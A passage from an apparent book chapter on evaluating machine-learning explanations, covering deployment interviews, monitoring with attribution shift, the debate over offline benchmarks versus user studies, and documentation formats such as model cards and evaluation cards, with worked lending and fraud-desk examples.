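*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) provides the best direct evidence on explanations in use. It reports interviews with about 50 people at about 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanations. The other 30 worked at about 20 companies, universities and non-profit groups and described what they had deployed or tried.

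Most deployed explanations went to the engineers who built the models, who used them mainly to find faults before release. Explanations rarely reached the people affected by a decision. Feature attribution was by far the most common kind, usually with Shapley values, and nobody reported deploying an explanation of a whole model.

Bhatt and colleagues list eight uses of explanations and the criteria each organisation used to compare explainers, all of which are offline metrics. In three cases, the explanations were for people who make decisions (loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators). All three organisations judged the explanations by completeness, which means that the feature contributions add up to the model's output. Exact Shapley values always have this property, so an explainer can meet the criterion before any of these people have seen an explanation.

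The organisations also relied on experts' intuition. One company, which explains credit models for financial institutions, has risk analysts check before launch that a model uses the same features a person would. It found that LIME's explanations often defied intuition, and it uses Shapley values. Some of those explanations may have been wrong, since LIME's results depend on random sampling. But choosing an explainer because its output looks sensible favours plausible explanations, which may not be accurate. Someone choosing an explainer this way for the radiograph networks might have picked one that highlighted the lungs.

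Another company, which detects drivers' facial expressions, found surprising explanations useful. It had trained one network to detect smiles and another to detect raised cheeks. Attributions showed its engineers that the cheek detector relied on the mouth, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. The engineers could check one video at a time, but they found no meaningful way to combine the attributions from 100 million frames. They could therefore miss a fault that appears in only a few videos.

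An insurer wanted to show customers which past drivers had most influenced their premiums. It used influence functions, which estimate how much each training case affects a prediction, but the calculation was too slow to run while customers waited. The calculation also kept returning the same few unusual drivers, who strongly influenced everyone's premium. These explanations were faithful if the estimates were accurate, but they did not show customers how the insurer priced similar drivers. More than half of the organisations preferred influence functions for finding influential training cases, but only one had deployed them.

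These interviews show what organisations did and found difficult, but they do not measure whether a loan officer or content moderator made better decisions with an explanation. Most of the organisations with experience of explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a group concerned with responsible practice, so they may have been more careful than average. The interviews also predate the widespread use of language models, whose written reasoning users now see directly.

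In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026) draw on their long experience as researchers and practitioners to describe how explanations can fail. In one example, a rejected loan applicant is told that employment stability counted against them, although the model does not use it. In another, two runs of SHAP on the same application, with different random seeds, produce different lists of important features. Both failures are credible, but the examples are illustrations and do not show how often such failures happen at real lenders.

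### Explanation shift as an alarm

Some of the data scientists whom Bhatt and colleagues interviewed wanted explanations for monitoring. One organisation could already measure how much each feature had drifted since training, but it wanted to know which of the drifting features mattered to the model. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, propose a method for this:

1. Compute attributions for held-out cases from the old data and label them 0.
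2. Compute attributions for the new cases, with the same model, and label them 1.
3. Train a simple classifier on half of these attributions to tell old from new.
4. Measure its AUC on the other half. A value near 0.5 means no alarm, and a higher value means that the model is responding to different features than before.

The classifier's own weights then indicate which features are responsible. None of these steps requires outcomes.

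Three old and three new applicants to the lender all have an income of 50. The contributions are relative to the average old applicant, who owes 20 and has missed one payment.

| Applicant | Debt | Missed payments | Risk | Contribution of debt | Contribution of missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 16 | 1 | 21 | −2 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 20 | 1 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 24 | 1 | 25 | +2 | 0 |
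| New 1 | 22 | 0 | 21 | +1 | −3 |
| New 2 | 26 | 0 | 23 | +3 | −3 |
| New 3 | 30 | 0 | 25 | +5 | −3 |

The risks are 21, 23 and 25 in both groups, so a monitor that watches only the model's outputs would notice nothing. The contributions do differ. If we guess that applicants with a larger contribution from debt are new, we rank the new applicant higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, for an AUC of 0.89. Using missed payments as well separates the groups perfectly. (A real check would need many more applicants, because a classifier can separate six cases by luck.)

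As with ERI-D, the result depends on the comparison group. If the new applicants' contributions were measured against their own averages, they would match the old ones exactly, and the alarm would not go off.

For a formula like the lender's, monitoring attributions adds little to monitoring the inputs, because each contribution is only a rescaled input. Its advantage is that it doesn't react to changes in features the model ignores, because those features contribute zero. If the lender also recorded each applicant's branch, which the formula does not use, opening a new branch would set off an input monitor but not an attribution monitor. When a model combines features in more complicated ways, attributions can also reveal a change in how the features occur together.

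Mougan and colleagues compared ways of detecting distribution shift using two artificial features whose correlation rose from 0 to 0.2 while each feature's own distribution stayed the same. The model predicted their product. With 50,000 samples, tests on the separate features found no significant difference (p = 0.33 and 0.60), but tests on their attributions did (p below 10⁻¹⁴⁰). This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of using attributions, because testing one feature at a time can't detect a change in correlation. The paper reports that a classifier trained on both inputs together also detects the change. However, that classifier raises a false alarm when a feature the model doesn't use shifts, and the attribution-based one does not.

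Another test used US census records. A model was trained on 2014 data from Californians to predict who commutes for more than 20 minutes, and the monitor compared those Californians with residents of each state in 2018. Californians in 2018 differed least from the 2014 group, and residents of Puerto Rico differed most, mainly because of citizenship status. For a model that predicts employment, the monitor's AUC was below 0.60 everywhere except Puerto Rico. These results are plausible, but they don't establish that the models' predictions were less accurate where the monitor's AUC was higher.

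An earlier version, *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues, 2022), presented the method as a better indicator of falling predictive performance than existing measures. In one test, attributions revealed a concept shift, but this required training a second model on new data with known outcomes and comparing the two models' attributions. A lender still waiting for repayments cannot do this. The 2023 version states that the method can't detect concept shift or predict a loss of performance, so it would not raise an alarm in the recession.

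The alarm also doesn't show whether the explanations have become worse. The classifier separates the groups in the table perfectly, even though all six applicants have exactly correct attributions. Conversely, an explainer that returned random numbers would not trigger the alarm. After an alarm, the lender still has to recompute faithfulness on the new cases.

### What records cannot settle without a comparison group

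Organisations collect operational records mainly to notice problems, and these records can mislead people who use them to compare systems. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with self-driving cars in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*. One company may report more crashes than another because its cars drive more miles or use busier roads. A fair comparison requires the number of miles driven, similar driving conditions and a suitable benchmark, such as human drivers in the same places.

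Complaint counts are also hard to interpret without knowing how many people saw the explanations. If a lender receives 30 complaints after showing explainer A's explanations to 10,000 applicants, and 10 after showing explainer B's to 1,000, A has more complaints but a lower rate, at 3 per 1,000 compared with 10 for B. The rates are comparable only if the two groups of applicants were similar and equally inclined to complain.

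Comparing results before and after a change can also mislead. Suppose a lender gives its loan officers explanations in January, and defaults fall from 50 to 40 per 1,000 loans over the next year. If defaults also fell from 50 to 42 at branches without explanations, the explanations may have prevented only 2 defaults per 1,000, assuming the two sets of branches would otherwise have changed alike. The officers may also have become more cautious and refused people who would have repaid. Defaults would then fall while the lender lost good customers, and its repayment records would not show that loss.

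The sepsis model's alerts could also make its predictions look more accurate, because an alert may prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and cultures, and the study's definition of sepsis depends on both. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that the recorded rate of sepsis had not changed after the new model was introduced, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. They did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

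Running the old version in the background, without alerting anyone, allowed a fair comparison with the new one. A lender can similarly test an explainer's faithfulness by computing explanations for live applications without showing them to anyone. This method can't test whether the explanations are useful, since an explanation that nobody sees can't change a decision. Even in the fraud experiments, the analysts were judging past purchases, so their decisions affected no customer's payment.

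## Surveys of evaluation practice, and the dispute over simplified benchmarks

The organisations that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed chose explainers using offline metrics and experts' intuition. Reviews of published research suggest that developers of explainers mostly test them in the same two ways.

### How researchers test new explainers

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, searched the titles of papers published at twelve leading computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020 for words such as "explain" and "interpret". They read the 606 papers they found and kept the 361 that dealt with explaining a machine-learning model. Of these, 312 introduced a new method. One in three of the 312 offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples of explanations that looked sensible, and one in five tested explanations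 with users.

Anecdotal evidence is weak even when nobody has cherry-picked it. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes an experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with random labels. The network could do no better than guess. Many popular explainers still produced a neat outline of a zero, much as they did for a properly trained network, so anyone judging them by a few pictures would have approved of them.

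Five years later, researchers had many alternatives to anecdotes. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) followed standard guidelines for systematic reviews to survey metrics that don't require human participants. They found 362 relevant publications and sorted more than 360 metrics into 41 groups that work in similar ways. They also list 30 earlier reviews. The XAI Evaluation Card, covered in the next section, draws on a review of eleven surveys.

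Metrics often disagree, so a researcher with many to choose from can report the ones that favor their own explainer. If 41 metrics ranked eight equally good explainers at random, each explainer would come first on about five of them. Real metrics are not random, but researchers can still choose among them in a similar way.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed more recent research, covering 617 explainability papers from three machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) in 2023 and 2024. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed. According to its answers, 77 percent of the papers proposed a new method, 56 percent tested faithfulness, 17 percent proposed a new metric and 11 percent included a user study. Only 11 percent formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve.

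Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 22. With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 70 to 96 percent. A few errors would have little effect on the figure of 77 percent for new methods, but they might have a large effect on the figure for user studies. If the model wrongly reported a user study in one of every twenty papers that had none, about two fifths of the user studies it counted would not exist.

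For the same reason, the difference between one in five and 11 percent doesn't show that user studies became rarer after 2020. The two reviews also covered different conferences and selected papers differently. Neither covered human-computer interaction conferences, where, as Moshkovitz and colleagues point out, user studies are more common. Still, both reviews indicate that most papers on explainers at machine-learning conferences have no evidence from users.

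Moshkovitz and colleagues also asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explainer. To evaluate the explanations, 15 compared them with expert knowledge, 13 used sanity checks, 12 used quantitative metrics and 4 ran user studies (they could give several answers). Eight had either assumed faithfulness or not evaluated it. Ease of use or good documentation influenced 18 respondents' choice of explainer, popularity influenced 16 and rigorous research influenced 10.

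Of the 34, 26 said that explanations had helped moderately or significantly, and 15 said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, so at least seven people gave both answers. Those seven may have been right that explanations helped, because a developer who uses an explanation to find a bug has good evidence that it was useful. But people can be wrong about this, as the meal judges were.

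### Different uses call for different criteria

Part of the disorder in evaluation has a good cause, which is that people want explanations for different purposes. In 2022, Liao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, asked 35 experts on explanations to rate the importance of 12 criteria for up to six uses of an explanation, on a five-point scale. They ran a similar survey with 32 online workers who had experience of investing, after teaching them what each criterion meant. These are some of the combined average ratings for two of the uses:

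| Criterion | Supporting a decision | Auditing a model |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.22 | 4.66 |
| Openness about the explanation's own limits | 4.24 | 4.36 |
| Completeness | 3.34 | 4.28 |
| Ease of understanding | 4.07 | 3.60 |
| Help in choosing what to do next | 3.97 | 3.34 |

An explanation is complete in this sense if it covers everything the model uses, or if it applies to many of the model's outputs. If a lender's model has two thousand features and an auditor has to find out whether postcode affects its decisions, a list of the six largest contributions for one applicant could easily omit postcode. The auditor therefore needs a longer list, while a loan officer with a few minutes for each application needs the short one. The experts rated completeness third of the 12 criteria for auditing and last for supporting a decision, which fits this example.

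Liao and colleagues suggest using the ratings as weights. An evaluator would score an explainer on each criterion, multiply each score by the criterion's rating for the intended use, and add up the results. Suppose explainer A scores 0.9 for completeness and 0.4 for ease of understanding, while explainer B scores 0.4 and 0.9. For auditing, A's total is

4.28 × 0.9 + 3.60 × 0.4 = 5.29

and B's is 4.95. For supporting a decision, A's total is 4.63 and B's is 5.00, so the better explainer depends on the use.

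However, a small change in one score can change the result. If B's score for ease of understanding were 0.8 instead of 0.9, A would score higher overall for both uses, because most of the ratings lie between 3 and 5 and the weights differ little. The ratings also don't measure how much of one quality people would give up for another, unlike the costs of the two kinds of error in the online shop example. Liao and colleagues advise caution about the numbers because the samples were small and the participants were judging imagined tasks.

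The experts' ratings varied significantly with the use (p = 0.038) but not with the field of application (investment, lending, hiring, medical diagnosis or the risk of reoffending). This is relevant to Doshi-Velez and Kim's question of what makes two tasks alike. If only the use mattered, a criterion that suited one use in medical diagnosis would also suit the same use in lending. But each expert considered only one field, which left about seven experts per field, so the survey could have missed quite large differences between fields.

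Openness about limits ranked second overall, after faithfulness. It includes stating the conditions under which an explanation holds, which people need to know before relying on the explanation in a new setting. Liao and colleagues note that few explainers provide this information.

At a seminar in spring 2025 at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, twenty researchers and practitioners also considered what explanations are used for. The resulting report, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, in *Explainability in Focus*, recommends different measures for different uses. If developers want explanations to improve a model, a primary measure is how well the person and the AI perform together. For auditing, the report calls this measure "not relevant" and recommends measuring how well the auditor understands the system, how faithful and stable the explanations are, how many cases they cover, and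 how much the auditor reports trusting the system.

Under this scheme, developers and auditors could reasonably make opposite choices. An explainer that quickly reveals a model's most common error but gives no information about rare cases might be the best one for developers and unacceptable to an auditor. The scheme is the considered judgement of the seminar's participants, who did not test it experimentally. One of its recommendations is also doubtful, because a plausible but false explanation could raise an auditor's trust and make the audit worse.

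### The charge of reductionism

If the right criteria depend on the use, a benchmark that specifies no use leaves something out. Some critics make a more fundamental objection, that benchmarks are reductionist. Their argument has three premises:

1. A benchmark measures one component in isolation, such as an explainer applied to stored data.
2. Usefulness depends on the whole arrangement, which includes the users, their task, the costs of errors and the procedure around the model.
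3. A measurement of one component in isolation does not determine how the whole arrangement will perform.

If all three premises are true, an explainer's benchmark score cannot be used as a measure of its usefulness. Critics tend to focus on the isolation of components and the importance of the whole, but the conclusion also requires the third premise.

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) give reasons to think that benchmarks isolate tasks from their context more than people admit. The title comes from a children's book about a museum that claims to contain everything in the world but has arbitrary rooms such as "The Carrot Room". Raji and colleagues argue that a benchmark for "general" vision or language cannot cover everything either, because any dataset is finite and comes from a particular context. They also cite machine-learning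 researcher Kiri Wagstaff's complaint that huge numbers of her colleagues had competed to classify the irises and mushrooms in two popular datasets, apparently without any effect on botany or mycology.

Raji and colleagues approve of the shared tests that researchers on speech recognition and machine translation adopted in the 1980s, when competitors worked on the same data and a referee scored the results. Those tests had a narrow, practical task, and researchers could measure their progress every hour instead of twice a year. Raji and colleagues object to general claims based on particular data, not to benchmarks themselves. They were writing about models rather than explanations, but a metric for "explanation quality" that specifies no task is open to the same objection.

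The premise that usefulness is a property of the whole arrangement has a close parallel in work on fairness. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) discusses the risk scores that help American judges decide whom to detain before trial. Suppose a tool recommends detaining 30 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups, and its developer advertises this as equal treatment. If a judge overrules a third of those recommendations for one group and none for the other, the court detains 20 of every 100 defendants in the first group and 30 in the second. The developer's claim still holds for the tool's recommendations but not for the court's decisions, which determine who is detained.

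Selbst and colleagues argue that calling a tool fair by itself is a category error, because fairness is a property of social and legal systems. Usefulness also depends on the social setting, but faithfulness is a relation between an explanation and a model. The lender can measure the fidelity of its surrogate without knowing anything about the loan officers. Their argument therefore counts against offline metrics only when people use those metrics as evidence of usefulness.

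They also object to describing a new context as a shift in the joint distribution of features and labels, as research on domain adaptation does. This criticism is fair for the reweighting formula described earlier, which has no variable for the loan officer, but less fair for Pearl and Bareinboim's formula, which can adjust for the officers' experience. Mathematics can therefore represent quite a lot of context if researchers know which parts of it to measure.

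Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) make a similar case about AI systems in general in *Reality Check*. They argue that the greatest weakness of benchmarks is that they leave out how people interpret and act on an AI's output. In their view, a benchmark can show how often a system answers accurately, but finding out whether AI assistants improve the quality of work requires studying people who use them.

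Chaszczewicz most directly supports the premise that a component's score does not determine how the whole performs. One case study concerns explainers for graph networks, which process data such as molecules, where bonds connect atoms. The first explainers looked good on artificial graphs with a known answer. Later studies disagreed about which explainer to use. One found a method called SubgraphX clearly the best, while two others preferred simple gradients. One team turned its results on ten real datasets into a decision tree for choosing an explainer. On a new dataset, the best explainer was one the tree never recommends, whatever options the user selects.

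If a ranking of explainers doesn't carry over from one dataset to another, it is unlikely to carry over to a hospital. However, these studies only compare offline tests with each other. Chaszczewicz's second argument addresses usefulness directly. It uses a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues about attributions with two properties: the contributions add up to the model's output, and the contributions for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate contributions. Shapley values have both properties. The theorem implies that people who use such attributions cannot in general do better than random guessing at tasks such as working out how to reverse a decision.

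The lender's refused applicant shows how an attribution can mislead someone who attempts that task. Low income contributed +2 points to this applicant's risk. A higher income would reduce the risk, but someone might infer from the +2 that it would add more. The +2 measures the difference from the average applicant, not the effect of changing the income. A careful reader can work out that effect from a formula this simple, but with a complicated model the attribution may not contain enough information to do so.

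The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers all models, so people may still do well with a particular model. But it casts doubt on judging explanations for decision-makers by whether the contributions add up to the output, a practice Bhatt and colleagues found at three organisations.

### The case for testing an explainer by itself

Sokol and Vogt agree that an algorithm is only one component and that usefulness depends on the rest, but they still want evaluators to test the algorithm separately, as software engineers do with parts of a program. A unit test checks one part, an integration test checks several together, a system test checks the whole program, and an acceptance test checks whether it meets its users' needs. Even within LIME, an evaluator could separately test the steps that choose how to represent the features, generate altered copies and fit the surrogate.

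Testing each part separately helps to locate a fault. If loan officers make poor decisions with LIME's explanations, a test of the whole system won't show whether LIME misdescribed the model, the chart was confusing or the officers ignored it. The lender wouldn't know whether to replace LIME, redesign the chart or train the officers.

Sokol and Vogt also warn that an explanation that is effective but incorrect is dangerous. A refused applicant who believes a false explanation of the refusal may pay off the wrong debt, and would have rated the explanation highly in a survey. A test of faithfulness could catch the error before any applicant saw the explanation.

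This reply is consistent with the premises of the reductionism argument, but it opposes a further conclusion that people may be tempted to draw from them, that evaluators should abandon offline metrics and test only with users. Engineers run unit tests even though they don't expect them to show whether customers will like a program.

Sokol and Vogt challenge the third premise when they argue that a new algorithm for an established type of explanation needs only algorithmic tests. Their example is counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have led to a different decision. Researchers have already tested this type on people, so Sokol and Vogt see no need for another user study each time someone finds a better way to compute it. If they are right, an algorithm's score and older evidence about users would together be enough to judge the whole system.

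That goes too far, and it is hard to reconcile with their own warning that results from user studies may not transfer to other uses. A new algorithm can change the kind of errors people encounter as well as the number. In the earlier example of crude and plausible errors, the explainer with fewer errors did more harm because its errors were of a different kind, even though both explainers could have presented their output in the same form.

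Other defenders of offline metrics point to the drawbacks of user studies, and Nauta and colleagues collect several of their arguments. User studies are expensive, and their results are rarely comparable. Small changes to an explainer's settings can also produce thousands of different explanations, too many to test on people. Some researchers add that testing with users too early can lead to a promising idea being dropped or a poor one being promoted, and that people favour simple explanations that match their expectations over ones that reflect what the model does.

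All of these arguments are against the claim that evaluators can easily measure the whole arrangement instead, not against the three premises. The experiments with fraud analysts support the complaints about cost and comparability, because their conclusions differed and even the larger one could have missed a valuable saving.

Critics are right that users reward plausibility when they rate explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues illustrate this with two heat maps for a model that has recognised a bird. If the highlighted region looks sensible, the model and the explanation may both be right, or both may be flawed. If it looks wrong, the fault may lie in either one. Someone who judges by appearance reaches the correct conclusion in only one of these four cases. But this is a reason to measure users' decisions instead of their opinions, as the second fraud experiment did.

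The reductionism argument also rests on the assumption that the evaluator wants to know whether an explanation is useful. But on Shanklin and colleagues' reading of the US rules, a lender must give the real reasons for a refusal whether or not they help the applicant. An auditor similarly wants to know what the model really does. In such cases, a valid measure of faithfulness would cover much of what the evaluator needs, although the inputs would still have to resemble those in deployment.

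The third premise does not hold in general. Engineers can predict how much weight a bridge will bear from tests on samples of its steel, because they know how the parts of a bridge share a load. Prediction from parts fails only where nobody knows how the parts combine. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider the objection that deep learning made great progress before anyone had a theory of it, so research on explanations might do the same. They reply that deep learning had a clear signal of success in measurably more accurate predictions, and that explanations have nothing comparable.

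Little is known about how people interact with explanations. Chen, Johnson and colleagues provided some evidence using simulated users, but only for tasks in which people have to study the explanation, whereas a loan officer may ignore it.

The third premise therefore holds as a description of what researchers currently know about most real decisions, but it could become false for a particular use if someone established the missing link. Until then, offline scores are more useful for rejecting explainers than for approving them. The lender's rule has low fidelity among the students, so it is unfit as a source of reasons for their refusal letters, however much the loan officers like it. Its fidelity was high for the old applicants, but the lender would still have needed an experiment to find out whether seeing the rule helped its officers make better loans.

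## Ways of reporting the context an evaluation is meant for

Before relying on an offline score, a reader needs to know which model, cases and people it came from. Researchers have proposed several standard forms for recording this. The best known is the model card, a short document that accompanies a trained model, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2019. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) proposes a similar document for explainers, and *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) proposes one for the metrics that score explanations (XAI stands for explainable AI). *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collects published test results for AI models and shows readers what information is missing. Reynolds proposes a record for each step in an argument from a test result to a claim about use.

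| Format | What it describes | Fields that bear most on transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | A model | Intended uses and users, out-of-scope uses, evaluation data |
| Explainability Fact Sheet | An explainer | Audience, function, caveats, validation |
| XAI Evaluation Card | A metric for explanations | Evaluation context, assumptions, known failure cases, limitations |
| Evaluation Card | A benchmark and the results reported on it | Test settings, source of the result, intended use |
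| Reynolds's record | One step from evidence to a claim | Object, population, conditions, outcome, period |

Sokol and Flach's sheet covers an explainer's functions, operation, usability, safety and validation, and they filled one in for LIME. They want developers to list the deployment contexts they have both envisaged and validated. A developer who writes "for loan officers" has envisaged a context but hasn't validated it until they test the explainer with loan officers. Sokol and Flach also want explanations to carry a warning when the case is unlike most of the training data, as the lender's students were.

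Model cards usually have a section on intended use. *Building Trust* (2024) points out that this section covers who will use the model and for what, but not how. For example, it has no obvious place to state whether loan officers see the model's explanation before or after forming their own opinion.

### A card for the deletion test

Gipiškis and Kurasova identified five recurring problems from eleven surveys of explanation metrics. Researchers introduce metrics without stating which property they measure, and report scores without the context in which they are valid. Few test how sensitive or stable a new metric is, few discuss disagreements between metrics, and many provide no code.

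Their card has 12 fields to address these problems. The middle column of the table gives a shortened version of their own example, a card for the deletion test. In the right-hand column, we fill in the card for the version of the test that we ran by hand on the lender's formula.

| Field | Gipiškis and Kurasova's example | The lender's test |
|---|---|---|
| Metric name | Deletion area under the curve | Average fall in risk as features are replaced |
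| Target property | Faithfulness | Faithfulness |
| Grounding level | Functionally grounded | Functionally grounded |
| Evaluation context | Attributions for single predictions by image or text models | Attributions for one application, scored by a linear formula |
| Assumptions | The replacement value is meaningful and does not artificially break the model | The average applicant (50, 20 and 1) is a sensible replacement |
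| Implementation available | Yes, with a link | Calculated by hand |
| Validation evidence | Highly sensitive to the replacement value | Replacing with zeros reverses the order of explainers A and B |
| Gaming risk | Pick features whose removal makes the input look unnatural | Try all six possible rankings and keep the one with the best score |
| Known failure cases | Correlated features, because the model may rely on one that is still present | Models that behave oddly at the replacement value |
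| Relationship to other metrics | Similar to comprehensiveness, often paired with the insertion test | Similar to the deletion area |
| Disagreement handling | Prefer it to the insertion test when the aim is to find features the model needs, as in a safety audit | Prefer averages to zeros if the refusal letter compares the applicant with typical ones |
| Limitations | May measure robustness to missing data instead of faithfulness | One applicant, no students, no evidence about loan officers |

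Gipiškis and Kurasova intend the card for studies that introduce a metric. Anyone who later applies the metric needs a new card, because they choose the baseline, and in the lender's case the baseline determines which explainer ranks first.

Two entries in the published example treat high scores as better, when lower scores are better. They say that a sudden drop in the model's confidence produces a high score, and that a good explanation scores too low when features are correlated. In Petsiuk and colleagues' test, the score is the area under the curve, which is small when confidence drops early. A developer who followed the card's wording would pick the worst explainer. The template has no field for whether high or low scores are better, but one would be easy to add.

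For transfer, the larger gap is in the "evaluation context" field. Authors have to give only the type of model, the type of data, and whether the explanations concern single predictions or the whole model. For the lender, that would be "linear formula, table of data, single predictions", which describes both the old applicants and the students. The entry for the radiograph networks would also be the same for the mixed sources and the Spanish images. Authors can therefore complete every field without recording the population, the users or the consequences of errors, though they could add these under "limitations" if they think of them.

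### Cards that a program fills in

Reuel and colleagues' software collects results that developers and testers have already published, instead of relying on people to complete forms. It currently covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For each result, it shows whether the settings needed to repeat the test are included, how much documentation the benchmark has, who reported the result, and whether the result is comparable with others. A plain-language view for policymakers also gives what the benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use.

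Reuel and colleagues examined reported results from tests of models rather than explanations. For 98.2 percent of the model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. More than one organisation had reported 181 of the measurements, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than the study's 5 percent threshold. Some of these differences may be due to chance, which the threshold does not take into account. Still, if scores often change when another organisation runs nominally the same test, we should expect larger changes when the cases and users are different too.

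### Reynolds's five fields

Reynolds's record has five fields:

- The object is whatever the study tested. It could be an explainer alone, or loan officers working with a model and its explanations.
- The population is the rule by which cases entered the study.
- The conditions are the settings and procedures, such as what appeared on the screen.
- The outcome is the quantity that the study recorded.
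- The period covers both the dates and the version of the system.

An evaluator completes the fields once for the study and once for the situation the claim is about, then compares the two versions. Each difference needs its own evidence. If the population differs, for instance, the evaluator could sample cases from the new one. If the outcome differs, someone has to test how the two outcomes are related, because putting both on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't make them equivalent.

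The entries have to be specific. If a developer and a bank both write "loan applications" under population, the fields appear to match even if the developer's applicants were all salaried and the bank's are not. A reader can check a more specific entry, such as "everyone who applied to this lender in 2025".

After the comparison, the evaluator marks each claim as supported, defeated or unresolved. In Reynolds's invented example, a law firm accepts a defect rate of up to 3 percent in its memos. If 2 of 200 memos are defective, the observed rate is 1 percent, but the 95 percent upper bound is 3.11 percent, so the claim is unresolved. The firm would need more memos of the same kind, and could not narrow the margin by adding easier ones.

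For a study meant to confirm a claim, Reynolds recommends a longer declaration, written before anyone sees the final results. Its 13 entries include the differences most likely to invalidate the claim, the rule for deciding whether the claim has passed, and the changes that would require a new test. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* similarly recommends that each study state what further evidence would extend its findings to other people, tasks, organisations and systems.

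### Two fraud studies and a live fraud desk

Suppose the online shop wants to know whether explanations would save money at its fraud desk over the next six months. Here are the five fields for the two experiments with its analysts and for the live desk:

| Field | Jesus and colleagues | Amarasinghe and colleagues | Live desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Three analysts with a fraud score and a list of six features | The same | The same analysts with the current model and the explainer the shop adopts |
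| Population | Past purchases that the model was unsure about, half of them fraudulent | Past purchases that the model was unsure about, 15 percent fraudulent | New purchases that the model is unsure about, at whatever fraud rate then holds |
| Conditions | No escalation, explanations always shown last | Escalation allowed, explanations always shown after the other stages | Escalation allowed, real customers, months of practice |
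| Outcome | Accuracy, frauds caught, time | Percent Dollar Regret, with partly assumed costs | Money lost and kept |
| Period | Before publication in 2021 | Before publication in 2023 | The next six months |

The two experiments match on the object and differ on the other four fields. The earlier forecast used the first experiment to predict the second, adjusting only for the fraud rate, and it failed when the analysts saw the score. The record would have shown in advance that the fraud rate was not the only difference, but not which of the other differences mattered.

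The second experiment is closer to the live desk, but every field still has a mismatch:

| Field | Mismatch with the live desk | New evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The shop may have retrained the model or changed the explainer | Faithfulness scores for the current model and explainer, then a trial with both |
| Population | The fraud rate and the kinds of purchase may have changed | A sample of current purchases chosen by a written rule |
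| Conditions | Fixed order, no feedback, no effect on customers | A trial that assigns live purchases at random to a screen with or without explanations |
| Outcome | Assumed costs in place of actual ones | Follow-up of payments, disputes and returning customers |
| Period | Fraudsters may have changed their methods | Results from the final weeks kept separate, and a new trial after any major change |

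Such a trial would have to be much larger than the earlier ones. If all purchases cost the same, an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall of one tenth in regret, from 8.9 percent with the score alone, requires roughly 13,000 to 15,000 purchases with explanations and as many without. At about a minute each, that is about four weeks of work for three analysts, so a live desk could manage it, although varying prices would push the number up. The claim that explanations cut regret by a tenth is therefore unresolved after the two experiments, and a live trial could settle it. (What the analysts learn from explanations on some purchases might affect their decisions on others. Switching the explanations on and off by the week might reduce this problem.)

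The outcome is the hardest field to match, because the shop never learns whether a purchase it blocked was honest. To find out, it could approve a small random share of the purchases that analysts wanted to block, and bear the cost of any fraud among them. Otherwise, its records would contain the losses from missed fraud but not those from turning away honest customers.

Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract" that covers such problems more directly than Reynolds's five fields. Evaluators state the capability being measured, the opportunities for error and the domain of use, as well as how the data were produced and who controls them. The shop has the best data about its fraud desk, but it may also have an interest in showing that the software it bought works. Lin and colleagues would let such organisations evaluate themselves if they are open about their definitions and methods,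 and would add outside replication where possible. They also advise planning for evaluation before deployment. For example, the shop would need to log which explanation an analyst saw, because nobody could reconstruct that later.

Even a successful live trial of one explainer wouldn't show that offline scores predict savings, because the score is the same for every purchase. Testing this would require trials of several explainers with different scores.

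### How fully developers complete model cards

Researchers have studied completed model cards mostly on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The results depend a great deal on which models they count:

| Source | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning From the Best* (2026) | 18 popular model cards | 12 discuss intended use, limitations, risks or misuse |
| *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) | 100 model cards | Over 90 percent give evaluation metrics, about 60 percent out-of-scope uses, about 20 percent anything on interpretability |
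| Earlier study cited in *When Models Meet Users* (2026) | 159,000 models | 18 percent report information on bias, 14 percent disclose training data |
| *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) | About 98,000 models | 16.7 percent have an entry for technical limitations |

The last of these examined AI bills of materials, which are machine-readable inventories of a model's components. Their fields for intended use and explainability were empty for every model. Many model cards describe intended uses, so the program that generated the inventories probably missed them. The empty fields therefore aren't good evidence of what developers document.

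The small samples look much better than the large ones. Popular models probably have more careful developers, while the large collections include many models that someone uploaded and forgot. A lender choosing a well-known model is therefore more likely to find a statement of limitations than the large surveys suggest. That statement may still not be useful, because *AI Transparency Atlas* reports that developers often mention limitations but rarely describe them in depth.

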